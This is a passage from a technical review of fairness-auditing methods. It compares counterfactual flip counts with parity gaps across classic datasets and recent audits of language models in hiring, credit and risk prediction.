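Black and colleagues call the reverse maps consistent with the originals. The results do point in the same direction, but their sizes differ more than "consistent" suggests. In another test, which covered only people whom the city's original score rated high-risk, even the direction changed. When the researchers mapped Black subjects to white ones, 216 did worse than their counterparts and 102 did better. When they mapped white subjects to Black ones, 190 did worse and none did better. They attribute the poor result to a shortage of training data, since fewer than 700 of the white subjects had high scores.

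Age caused another problem in the same test. The white high-risk subjects were all quite young, while the Black high-risk subjects varied more in age. The generator had to match the white distribution, so it gave some older Black subjects younger counterparts. The classifier relied heavily on youth as a sign of risk and rated those counterparts as higher risk. An auditor could read the resulting flips as favouring Black subjects, when they mostly reflect the age difference between the groups.

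### Moving everyone to a privileged baseline

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* avoids matching by setting each applicant's protected features to the values of a "privileged" group, leaving the other features unchanged, and scoring the application again. As reported in the section on cancellation, 8.0% of decisions on Adult flip, but only 0.90% are harmed, meaning they are rejections that would become acceptances with the privileged group's values. On COMPAS, 2.7% flip and 2.65% are harmed.

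The other flips on Adult, 7.1% of all decisions, must then be acceptances that would become rejections at the baseline. The classifier accepts only 12.8% of people, so it would reject more than half of those it now accepts.

This result is strange if the baseline is the favoured value of every attribute. The classifier is a logistic regression, in which each feature pushes the score in a fixed direction, so moving everyone to the most favoured sex, race and age group could only turn rejections into acceptances. At least one of the baseline values must therefore lower people's scores. Age is the most likely candidate, because the paper lists people aged forty or over as disadvantaged, while the classifier predicts income and older workers usually earn more. But the age feature counts against the applicant in the paper's one worked example, and the paper doesn't break down the flips by attribute,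 which would settle the question.

COMPAS is simpler because the only protected attribute is race, with white defendants as the baseline. White defendants' records don't change, so their decisions can't flip. Changing race moves every Black defendant's score in the same direction. The harmed share is 42 of 1,584 test cases, which also rounds to 2.7%, so probably every flip was harmful. Once the classifier counted race against Black defendants, this design could not have found a flip in their favour. The flipped and harmed shares are therefore nearly equal partly because of the method.

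The choice of baseline also affects who counts as harmed. If the auditor instead marked every defendant as Black, the Black defendants' decisions would stay the same and some white defendants would lose their low-risk rating. The harm rate would then be zero, even though the classifier was the same. The harm rate depends on group size as well. About 60% of the defendants are Black, so 42 harmed cases are 2.65% of all defendants but roughly 4.4% of the Black defendants, the only people who could have been harmed.

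This kind of audit can rank cases for human review. On the Adult dataset, reviewers who started with the largest changes in score would find half of the harmed applicants in the first 1% of decisions, compared with 32% if they selected cases by group membership.

Automatic correction is less attractive. Changing every flagged decision to its baseline result raises women's impact ratio on Adult from 0.078 to 0.449. The paper attributes the remaining disparity to features such as education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes. FlipTest's flips would include those differences because its counterparts also differ in such features. But the correction withdraws acceptances from the 7.1% of people who would be rejected at the baseline and adds them for only the 0.90% who were harmed, so the overall acceptance rate would fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

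### Distance, causation and justified differences

FlipTest has no privileged baseline, but its results depend on which people the auditor considers similar. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to decide. Even the units can affect the results. They didn't rescale the law school data, so a difference of one LSAT point counted as much as a difference of one full point in grade average, although LSAT scores vary over a much wider range.

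The order in which a method matches features can change a person's counterpart. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) matches people on one feature at a time, following a causal diagram. It preserves a person's rank on the first feature, then their rank on the next among people with similar values of the first. In a simulated example, a model gives one person a score of 18.2%. The counterpart's score is 61.4% if the first feature affects the second, and 56.3% if the second affects the first. Ordinary optimal transport gives 56.5%. If the cutoff were 60%, this person would be in the flipset only under the assumption that the first feature affects the second.

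Average differences vary much less between matching methods. On law school data, Fernandes Machado and colleagues compare three ways of making white counterparts for Black students. For a model that uses race, the average difference in predicted probability is between 37 and 38 percentage points with all three. For a model that doesn't use race, it is 18 or 19 points, whereas changing only the race field would produce no difference. The agreement is reassuring about the averages but not about the individual pairs. The algebra behind Black and colleagues' theorem applies to scores as well as decisions, so any map that reproduces the white students faithfully will give an average difference equal to the gap between the two groups' average scores.

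*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* acknowledges that there is no quantitative rule for choosing among maps. The paper proves that optimal transport gives the same counterparts as a causal model in certain cases, including common linear models, but an auditor usually can't confirm that one of these cases applies. Both methods had problems in the paper's law school example. A simple causal model gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, while optimal transport kept the grades within range but found poor matches for unusual students.

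When a decision flips, the auditor can't conclude that group membership caused the change. A woman and her counterpart may differ in several features, and the classifier may be responding to any of them. Black and colleagues treat flipsets and transparency reports as starting points for methods that test each feature's influence directly. They could confirm the role of hair length in the hiring model only because they knew the model's weights.

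Some flips are justified. Fernandes Machado and colleagues cite a study of surgery during childbirth in the United States. They argue that if Black mothers have less surgery because their babies tend to be smaller, the difference is not discriminatory in itself. Mapping Black mothers to other mothers would tend to make the babies heavier, so a rule based only on the baby's weight could produce many flips, nearly all in one direction.

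A single counterpart is also weak evidence for an individual complaint. Situation testing, which Thanh and colleagues proposed in 2011, depends less on any one match because it compares the outcomes of two sets of people similar to the complainant, one with the protected status and one without. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez, 2025) extends the method by choosing the people without the protected status for their similarity to a counterfactual version of the complainant rather than to the complainant's actual record.

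### Comparing people with the same record

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) instead searches for subgroups in which a decision is strongly associated with a protected attribute. It splits the population by features such as state, race or age, choosing at each step the split that gives the strongest average association. It then checks the subgroups on data it did not use in the search and corrects for the number of tests. The developer can also name "explanatory" attributes, such as qualifications, and measure the association among people who share them.

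The main example simulates a pricing scheme like that of the retailer Staples, which offered discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. Across the United States, 6% of lower-income customers and 6% of higher-income customers paid the high price. Among white Californians, the shares were 8% and 4%. Among Black men in New York, they were 4% and 1%. These differences do not appear in the national figures. Places with little or no difference may have diluted them, even if no place had the opposite bias. The example measures association with mutual information, which has no direction, so a developer has to read the accompanying tables to see which income group paid more.

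Tramèr and colleagues point out that an experiment with invented customer profiles could miss the problem, because location acted as a proxy for income. FairTest and FlipTest avoid this weakness by using the correlations in real data, but they compare different people.

Black and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses only the number of prior arrests. It rates people with no arrests as low-risk and people with two or more as high-risk, and decides at random for those with one. Members of the first group tend to have more arrests than members of the second. FairTest detected the overall association between group and rating, but the association weakened in every subgroup it examined, because the classifier treats people with the same number of arrests the same way regardless of group. FlipTest matched people roughly by rank, so a first-group member with three arrests would be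 matched with a second-group member with about one. It found 2,572 flips in 10,000, all against the first group. The two arrest distributions imply a true gap of about 28 points, close to FlipTest's net figure of 26.

Both results are correct. If arrests are a good reason to rate someone as high-risk, the relevant comparison is between people with equal numbers of arrests, and FairTest is the better tool. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, an auditor who makes that comparison accepts biased records as a justification for the ratings, and FlipTest is more likely to expose the bias.

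## Opposed changes behind small gaps in language model decisions

Because a language model can decide from a written description of a person, an auditor can change a few words to switch the person's group instead of searching for a similar person in another group. Pan and colleagues used such swaps to test whether models make fairer decisions when they write out their reasoning first. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions. In their results, reasoning raised the flip rate every time, while the parity gap changed little and in no consistent direction.

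### Answers with and without reasoning

Pan and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2025, each with about 32 billion parameters: QwQ, Qwen3, and R1-Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. They took 5,000 records each from Adult, COMPAS and Credit, a dataset of credit-card customers. A program turned each record into a short paragraph, then produced a second version with a different sex (Adult and Credit) or race (COMPAS, coded only as White or Non-White). The two versions differed in one adjective and, where sex changed, the pronouns.

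Each model answered every yes-or-no question twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once immediately, with an empty block inserted where the reasoning would go. Testing three models on three datasets gave nine settings and 41,404 usable pairs of answers. In eight settings, nearly all of the 5,000 pairs were usable. R1-Distill on COMPAS had only 1,430 usable pairs, because the model mostly refused to predict reoffending when it answered without reasoning.

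| | Same answer to both versions, with reasoning | Flip, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both versions, without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 (created) |
| Flip, without reasoning | 620 (resolved) | 68 |

Reasoning raised the overall flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%, with increases of 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points across all nine settings. The parity gap rose in four settings, fell in four and stayed the same in one. It never changed by more than 3.5 points, and in six settings it changed by 1.5 points or less. Someone who saw only the gaps could reasonably conclude that reasoning sometimes helps, sometimes hurts and usually doesn't matter much.

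The gap in this study is the absolute net difference, because both groups' versions come from the same records. Cancellation therefore accounts for the whole difference between the flip rate and the gap. It doesn't in the triage audit by Young and Matthews, where the two measures cover different decisions, but their results are similar. When they asked five models to reason step by step, flip rates rose for four. Mistral-Small-3.2's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 46.9%, while its gap rose from 0.2 to 0.5 points. Agreement with human triage decisions fell for all five models.

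### How the gap shrank as flips increased

With reasoning, Qwen3's gap on Adult shrank even though more pairs flipped. Without reasoning, 107 of the 5,000 pairs (2.1%) flipped and the gap was 1.2 points. With reasoning, 394 pairs (7.9%) flipped and the gap was 0.6 points. A parity audit would record an improvement, although almost four times as many predictions depended on the person's sex or on the words that conveyed it.

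Reasoning resolved 75 of the 107 earlier flips and created 362 new ones. In 186 of the new flips, the model predicted an income above $50,000 only for the man's version, and in 176 only for the woman's. These nearly cancel, leaving a net difference of 10 pairs in 5,000, or 0.2 percentage points. The flip counts and the gaps imply that the 107 flips without reasoning split roughly 83 to 24 and the 394 with reasoning about 212 to 182, so flips became much more common and much less one-sided.

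Pan and colleagues give full splits for the other two models. In the next table, the first number in each split counts the pairs in which only the man's or White version got a "yes", and the second counts those in which only the woman's or Non-White version did. A positive gap means the man's or White version got "yes" more often.

| Model and dataset | Split without reasoning | Split with reasoning | Gap without, in points | Gap with, in points |
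|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, Adult | 134 : 27 | 235 : 217 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| QwQ, COMPAS | 14 : 1 | 82 : 269 | +0.3 | −3.7 |
| QwQ, Credit | 114 : 10 | 233 : 365 | +2.1 | −2.6 |
| R1-Distill, Adult | 68 : 30 | 348 : 319 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| R1-Distill, COMPAS | 0 : 4 | 63 : 116 | −0.3 | −3.7 |
| R1-Distill, Credit | 5 : 5 | 276 : 207 | 0.0 | +1.4 |

QwQ's results on Adult resemble Qwen3's. McNemar's statistic for its flips falls from 71, which is overwhelming evidence of a lean towards men, to 0.7, which is no evidence of a lean, even though the number of flips rises from 161 to 452.

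Part of that fall in the gap was a real improvement. Reasoning resolved 125 flips in which only the man's version had received the high-income prediction, compared with 27 in which only the woman's version had. It also created 443 new flips that split almost evenly, 231 to 212. Both measures are needed to describe the effect of reasoning, because the parity gap shows that the model's lean towards men weakened, while the flip rate shows that the swap now changes many more predictions.

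On COMPAS, all 351 of QwQ's flips with reasoning were new. They split 82 to 269, so they did not cancel out, and the gap moved to 3.7 points. Pan and colleagues call a version "favoured" if it alone receives a "yes", but on COMPAS a "yes" is a prediction of reoffending. In the 269 pairs, only the Non-White version received a "yes", so the White version got the better result.

The paper's pooled split of created flips, 1,638 to 1,870, has the same problem. It combines predictions of high income with predictions of reoffending and default, so it is not a useful measure of who gained.

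QwQ's results on Credit show why the sign of a gap matters. Without reasoning, the model predicted default more often for the man's version, with a gap of 2.1 points. With reasoning, it predicted default more often for the woman's, with a gap of 2.6 points. The signed gap therefore moved by 4.7 points, while the absolute gap, which the paper reports, grew by only 0.5.

Pan and colleagues argue that the gap changes visibly only when the created flips lean clearly towards one group. This is true of the four settings in which the absolute gap rose, but they overlook the resolved flips. QwQ's gap on Adult fell by 1.7 points even though its created flips were nearly balanced, a larger change than the 1.4-point rise for R1-Distill on Credit, which they count as visible.

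### Why reasoning creates more flips than it resolves

The result in the paper's title is that created flips outnumber resolved ones by more than five to one. This ratio does not measure any lean towards one group, such as the split of 82 to 269, and would be the same if the created flips split evenly.

Much of the imbalance between created and resolved flips comes from the starting numbers. Before reasoning, 40,716 pairs had matching answers and only 688 had different ones, so nearly sixty times as many pairs could gain a flip as could lose one. Reasoning resolved 90% of the existing flips and created flips in 8.6% of the matching pairs.

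Pan and colleagues make the point formally. Let p be the probability that reasoning turns a "no" into a "yes", and q the probability that it turns a "yes" into a "no". Suppose that the two versions in a pair change independently of each other. A pair that starts with two "no" answers becomes a flip if exactly one of them changes, which has probability 2p(1 − p). A pair that starts with two "yes" answers becomes a flip with probability 2q(1 − q). A pair that starts with different answers ends in agreement if exactly one answer changes. Therefore

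expected created flips = 2p(1 − p) × (pairs with two "no" answers) + 2q(1 − q) × (pairs with two "yes" answers)

expected resolved flips = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] × (pairs with different answers)

For Qwen3 on Adult, p is about 7.7% and q is about 10.4%. The model started with 3,720 pairs of "no" answers, 1,173 pairs of "yes" answers and 107 flips. The formulas predict 744 created flips and 18 resolved flips, but the actual counts were 362 and 75.

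In all nine settings, the calculation correctly predicts more created than resolved flips, but it exaggerates the imbalance. It predicts about two to seven times as many created flips as actually occur, and about a half to a tenth as many resolved ones. The calculation assumes that the answers to the two versions are independent, but they tend to change together because the versions share almost all of their text.

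This makes the five-to-one ratio much less surprising. It doesn't explain the rise in the flip rate, but another feature of the data partly does. Without reasoning, some of the models output "no" for nearly everyone. QwQ predicted reoffending for only 0.2% of the COMPAS versions, so very few flips were possible. With reasoning, it predicted reoffending for 52%.

The Qwen3 results are better evidence that reasoning itself makes answers more sensitive to the swap. On Adult, the model's share of "yes" answers rose only from 25% to 28%, while its flip rate nearly quadrupled. On Credit, the share fell from 36% to 34%, but the flip rate rose from 0.5% to 2.1%.

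The pattern also appeared in smaller tests of two models from other families, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with up to 1,000 pairs per dataset. Reasoning created 614 flips and resolved 82. Neither model was built to reason before answering, so the researchers had to prompt them to do so.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts both groups' answers almost equally, so an audit of group rates can't detect its effect. This step in the paper's argument looks unreliable. In the table of group rates for QwQ on COMPAS, "yes" answers rise by 52.5 points for White versions and 51.3 for Non-White ones, but the pair counts for the same setting imply rises of 49.9 and 53.9 points. The two sets of figures can be reconciled if the table actually compares original records with their edited copies and about a third of the defendants are White. If so, reasoning did shift the two groups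 differently in this setting, and a signed parity gap would detect the difference. The paper's conclusion holds only for settings like Adult, where the new flips are balanced.

### Are balanced flips bias or instability?

A balanced set of flips has at least two possible explanations. The model may favour men in some kinds of case and women in others, as the invented shortlisting system did with engineering and nursing. Or its answers may be so sensitive to wording that almost any change, even one unrelated to sex, would reverse some of them.

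Pan and colleagues rule out one kind of randomness. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word, so the same input should produce the same output. They conclude that sampling variation can't explain why created flips outnumber resolved ones. (Even this setting isn't always enough, since Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a hosted model still disagreed with itself.)

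A model can repeat the same answer and still be sensitive to small changes. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that greedy decoding makes a model's answers to uncertain problems look settled, although a small disruption to the model can change whether they are right. Changing a pronoun is also a small disruption and may alter a long chain of reasoning, as replacing a word elsewhere in the paragraph with a synonym might.

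The models' confidence doesn't settle the question either. Pan and colleagues stopped the reasoning at ten points, forced an answer each time and recorded the probability of "yes". Among created flips, the average difference in probability between the two versions grew from 2 percentage points without reasoning to 84 by the end. Typically the model kept its initial answer on one version and drifted to the opposite answer on the other. The researchers describe this as bias that spreads and grows through the reasoning. But a model that has written an argument for "yes" will almost certainly answer "yes", so we should expect the same near-certainty even if something trivial first tipped the argument that way.

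A better check is to make a change that shouldn't matter and count the flips it causes. Pan and colleagues didn't run this control, but Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did in *Compared to What?*, using two other models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender was irrelevant and swapped the gender words in one version. In another, they reworded a sentence so that a similar share of the text changed.

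| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

The difference was not statistically significant for the smaller model, and for the larger one it was significant but only 1.4 points. Most of the answers that changed with gender in this test therefore can't count as evidence of gender bias. Rewording can accidentally change the meaning of a medical case, so the comparison may somewhat understate the effect of swapping gender, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

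If the models in the main study were similarly unstable, that would explain most of the balanced flips on Adult, but not QwQ's split of 82 to 269 on COMPAS, which is far too uneven to be due to chance.

Young and Matthews found a clear example of the distinction in DeepSeek-V3.1's triage decisions. Giving a patient a different name of the same gender changed the urgency level in 9.9% of pairs, with almost no lean in either direction. Changing both gender and name changed it in 12.0%, but the model rated the woman's version less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man's. This lean shows that instability doesn't explain all of the gender effect, though an auditor might dismiss the effect as instability because the two flip rates are so close.

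When flips are balanced overall, their direction can't distinguish opposed biases from fragile reasoning, but their direction within subgroups can. If the 394 Qwen3 flips on Adult come from opposed biases, something in the records, such as occupation or marital status, should help predict which version received the high-income answer. Little or nothing in the records should predict this if the flips come from fragile reasoning. Pan and colleagues have released all their models' outputs, so other researchers could test this. They would need to check any pattern on records they hadn't used to find it.

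The remedy depends on the cause of the flips. Averaging a model's answers over several rewordings of a case should reduce flips caused by fragile reasoning, but it would leave a consistent preference for men in one occupation and women in another. Until someone tests which cause explains the Adult results, it is safer to say that reasoning makes predictions more sensitive to the swap than to say that it makes the model more biased against a group.

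### Equal approvals with one-sided internal sensitivity

In the reasoning study, counting flips revealed changes that the gap did not show. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) describes a case in which the gap is small and flips are also rare. The two Bank of England researchers gave Google's Gemma-3-12B model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income and loan details, but one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans.

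The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one, so opposed biases could have affected at most 1.5% of the pairs. The model's confidence in its decisions was also about equal for the two groups, including among applicants with similar credit scores. An auditor using every outcome measure discussed so far would find nothing to report.

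Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the model's internal numerical states as it processed applications and found that they differed on average between the two sets of names. To test whether this difference could influence decisions, they altered the states directly for a sample of 100 pairs, in which the model approved 32 white-named and 31 Black-named applications.

Moving the states for approved white-named applications towards the pattern for Black names turned almost all of the approvals into refusals, but moving the states for refused Black-named applications towards the pattern for white names produced few approvals. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which suggests the result depends on racial associations and not just on a change of name.

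Part of the contrast may have nothing to do with race. It compares approvals that become refusals with refusals that become approvals, and the model may be easier to shift towards refusal. Refused applications with white names also rarely became approvals. The direction also differed between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, which also approved the two groups at similar rates, the changes had the most effect on approved applications with Black names. In a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, the changes made the output too incoherent to interpret.

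Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outcomes is not enough and that regulators should also require tests of a model's internal states. There is a good case for some additional testing, but the experiment doesn't show that the model treated any applicant unfairly. The researchers changed the model's internal states far more than a different name does, and the unaltered model's approval decisions were almost equal.

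The experiment challenges the assumptions that equal outcomes mean the model has no usable information about race and that the equality will last. An outcome audit covers one version of a model, one set of instructions and one range of applications. A lender that changes any of these should repeat the swap test. One-sided internal sensitivity is a reason to include a wider range of cases in the repeat test. An internal test can't replace the swap test, because it doesn't measure how often real decisions change or whom they favour.

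## How the direction of bias varies across language models

Résumé audits differ on which group language models favour. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several audits that found a preference for women, and a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations reflected the masculine framing of job adverts in male-dominated fields. The paper suggests that the direction may depend on the task and the wording of the advert. Averaging over models or tasks would hide such differences, as would an unsigned measure.

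### Fourteen models screening the same jobs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked fourteen models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each job applicant should get a phone interview. They followed the design that Kline, Rose and Walters had used with human employers, and wrote four pairs of applications for each of about 6,000 adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. This gave 24,024 pairs per model. The applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs in which one name was a man's and the other a woman's.

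In the table, a positive gap favours white or male names. Gaps in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Model | Race gap, in points | Flips favouring white : Black names | Flip rate (race) | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 : 443 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | 871 : 904 | 7.4% | (+0.11) |
| GPT-oss-120b | (−0.16) | 1,382 : 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
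| Llama-3.3-70B | (−0.16) | 428 : 467 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (−0.35) | 1,099 : 1,183 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 926 : 1,016 | 8.1% | (−0.03) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 786 : 881 | 6.9% | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 : 527 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 : 354 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 404 : 571 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 985 : 1,234 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
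| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 543 : 792 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 : 895 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 : 2,183 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

The direction of bias changed between OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, close to the 2.1-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large employers. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no detectable gap, though the data can't rule out a gap of up to about half a point in favour of Black names. Reported without their signs, the three gaps of 2.12, 0.61 and 0.14 would look like the steady decline of a single bias, and a reader wouldn't know that GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names.

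None of the other models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, although Gemma-4-31B's small gap is not significant after the same correction. The average race gap across all fourteen models is 0.58 points in favour of Black names, which would badly mislead an employer using either GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama-3.1-8B.

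Gao and colleagues report the two kinds of flip separately, which shows how many flips cancel out in the gap. GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero gap comes from 871 flips in favour of white names and 904 in favour of Black names, and its flip rate is higher than GPT-3.5-turbo's. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B have the same net difference, 249 pairs in favour of Black names, but DeepSeek's comes from 2,219 flips and Qwen's from 1,335.

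This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4-mini is more biased than GPT-3.5-turbo. The newer model had more room for flips because it accepted 78% of applications, while the older one accepted 91%. Gao and colleagues also didn't measure how often a model changes its answer to an identical application, which can happen even with the greedy decoding they used. The results for GPT-oss-120b suggest some instability in the procedure. The model accepted 13% of applications in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the applications were of the same kind, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

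Even separate counts can hide a pattern if they combine different kinds of cases, as the totals for engineering and nursing did. The gender counts here include both pairs with Black names and pairs with white names, so a preference for Black women over Black men could offset a preference for white men over white women.

### Real applications assessed with both methods

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, compared group rates and ran a swap test on the same files. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview, and transcribed the interviews. Two thirds of these applicants were women, 45% were Black, 39% were white and 10% were Hispanic.

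*The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a research summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes a test in which GPT-3.5 rated real applicants from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers then calculated impact ratios with three cutoffs. When only a 5 counted as success, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and men and women were nearly equal. When a 3 was enough, all the ratios were close to parity. The summary describes the ratios as too imprecise for strong conclusions.

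For the swap test, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, removed details such as references to a husband or wife, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities chosen at random. They then tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

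The models rated women's versions higher than men's on average, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions higher than white ones. Most differences were below 0.2 standard deviations of the ratings, and the racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models. The swap test could detect such small effects because it compared versions of the same application, which removes the variation between applicants that made the impact ratios imprecise.

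In further tests of GPT-3.5, Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions, removed the interview transcripts, told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The differences remained in the same direction each time.

Removing names, pronouns and other obvious cues from the real applications barely changed the impact ratios, and language models could still often infer an applicant's race and gender from what remained.

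The paper reports only signed average differences in rating, so it could hide opposite effects on different applicants.

### Post-training as an explanation

Both research teams suggest that post-training may explain the preference for women and minority applicants. In post-training, developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, partly to prevent offensive or discriminatory answers. Gao and colleagues propose that early models reproduced biases in that text, that post-training then overcorrected for those biases in later models, and that better methods are now reducing the overcorrection. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), however, say in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that the cause is unclear.

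Neither team tested the explanation. A direct test would be to run the same audit on a model before and after post-training. The trend across model generations is weak evidence for it because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the fourteen-model audit.

The two audits also found opposite biases in GPT-3.5. It favoured white and male names when screening short profiles for entry-level jobs, but women and minority applicants when rating long files for teaching jobs. The teams may have used different versions of the model, and the tasks differ in several ways. But if the direction of bias can depend on the task, we can't attribute a reversal between older and newer models entirely to their age.

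As further evidence, Gao and colleagues report that models with a stronger preference for Black names also tend to have a stronger preference for women. A single cause, such as post-training, could produce both. Their figures give a correlation of about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but this depends entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo. Without it, the correlation is about −0.07. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women but no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap and only a modest preference for women.

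### Changing the wording of the advert

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, kept the candidates the same and changed the job advert. They wrote two versions of each of 20 adverts. One version used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases that can be code for excluding people, such as "seamless cultural fit". Six small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scored from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate whose description gave their race and almost nothing else.

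With inclusive wording, Gemma 3 scored non-white candidates up to 2.03 points higher than white ones. With the coded wording, Mistral scored them 1.27 points lower. These results disappear in the averages across all six models:

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Coded wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
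| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Non-white candidates' scores fall further than white candidates' when the wording is coded, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty. But non-white candidates start from higher scores, and on average every non-white group still scores at least slightly above white candidates. The averages for coded adverts therefore obscure Mistral's large bias in favour of white candidates. The other five models must have favoured non-white candidates by about 0.6 points on average to outweigh it.

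The direction of the gender difference also depended on the wording. In a separate set of 40 adverts, half used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women scored 0.13 points lower than men for the competitive adverts and 0.42 points higher for the collaborative ones. Averaging the two gives women a small advantage of about 0.15 points and hides the reversal. (The researchers tested how each gender's scores changed with the wording, and only the change for women was significant. They didn't test the gap between men and women within each type of advert.)

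The sizes of these effects may not carry over to résumé screening. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge, a bare profile with an explicit race label probably exaggerates them. The model is also asked an unusual question, whether a job suits a person. If an employer states in an advert that it welcomes underrepresented candidates, that is arguably a reason to recommend the job to them.

The paper gives signed averages for each group but no counts of which candidate scored higher on each advert. Gemma 3 could therefore have favoured white candidates for a few jobs, which would have only slightly reduced the average advantage for the other candidates.

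### Choosing between two people

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested 20 models by having them choose between a man and a woman. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report. Each person came with a document, such as an application letter or a manager's assessment. The models compared the same two documents twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time. Being chosen meant a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, in 12 scenarios and a loss, such as a layoff or an eviction, in another 12.

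The models chose the woman in 56.4% of the favourable decisions and the man in 51.3% of the unfavourable ones. Both results favour women, although the second does so only very slightly. If all the choices were pooled regardless of their consequences, women would be chosen about 52.6% of the time, but being chosen for eviction would then count as a success.

The pooled figures also combine scenarios with somewhat different results. Models significantly favoured women in 10 of the 12 favourable scenarios, all except the two medical ones (emergency treatment and an organ transplant). Among the unfavourable scenarios, the only significant difference was that models blamed men more often for conflicts in relationships.

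Rozado reports the overall share of choices that went to each gender, which is equivalent to a signed average. Let w be the share of document pairs in which a model chooses the woman both times, and m the share in which it chooses the man both times. In all other pairs it sticks with the same document, so it chooses one woman and one man. Therefore

share of choices that go to women = 1/2 + (w − m)/2

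A share of 56.4% means that w − m is 12.8 percentage points. Gender might have decided 12.8% of the comparisons, all in favour of women, or 67.2%, made up of 40% in favour of women and 27.2% in favour of men. The published share would be the same in both cases, but Rozado has released every decision, so other researchers could count w and m.

Some of those choices would be noise, because the models ran at their default settings, which usually allow random variation. In favourable scenarios, the models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time, so document order had about as much influence as gender.

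Rozado notes that an earlier study also found a preference for women when models compared two résumés, but results closer to parity when they assessed résumés one at a time. One possible reason is that ratings allow ties. Two similar résumés can both score 8 out of 10, but a forced choice has to separate them, and a very slight preference may be enough to do it. (The next section describes a direct test of whether the format can reverse a bias.)

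### Interviews and salaries

The same model can favour women in one hiring decision and men in another. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the interview decisions of the fourteen-model audit. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that the model estimated salaries $899 higher, on average, for men.

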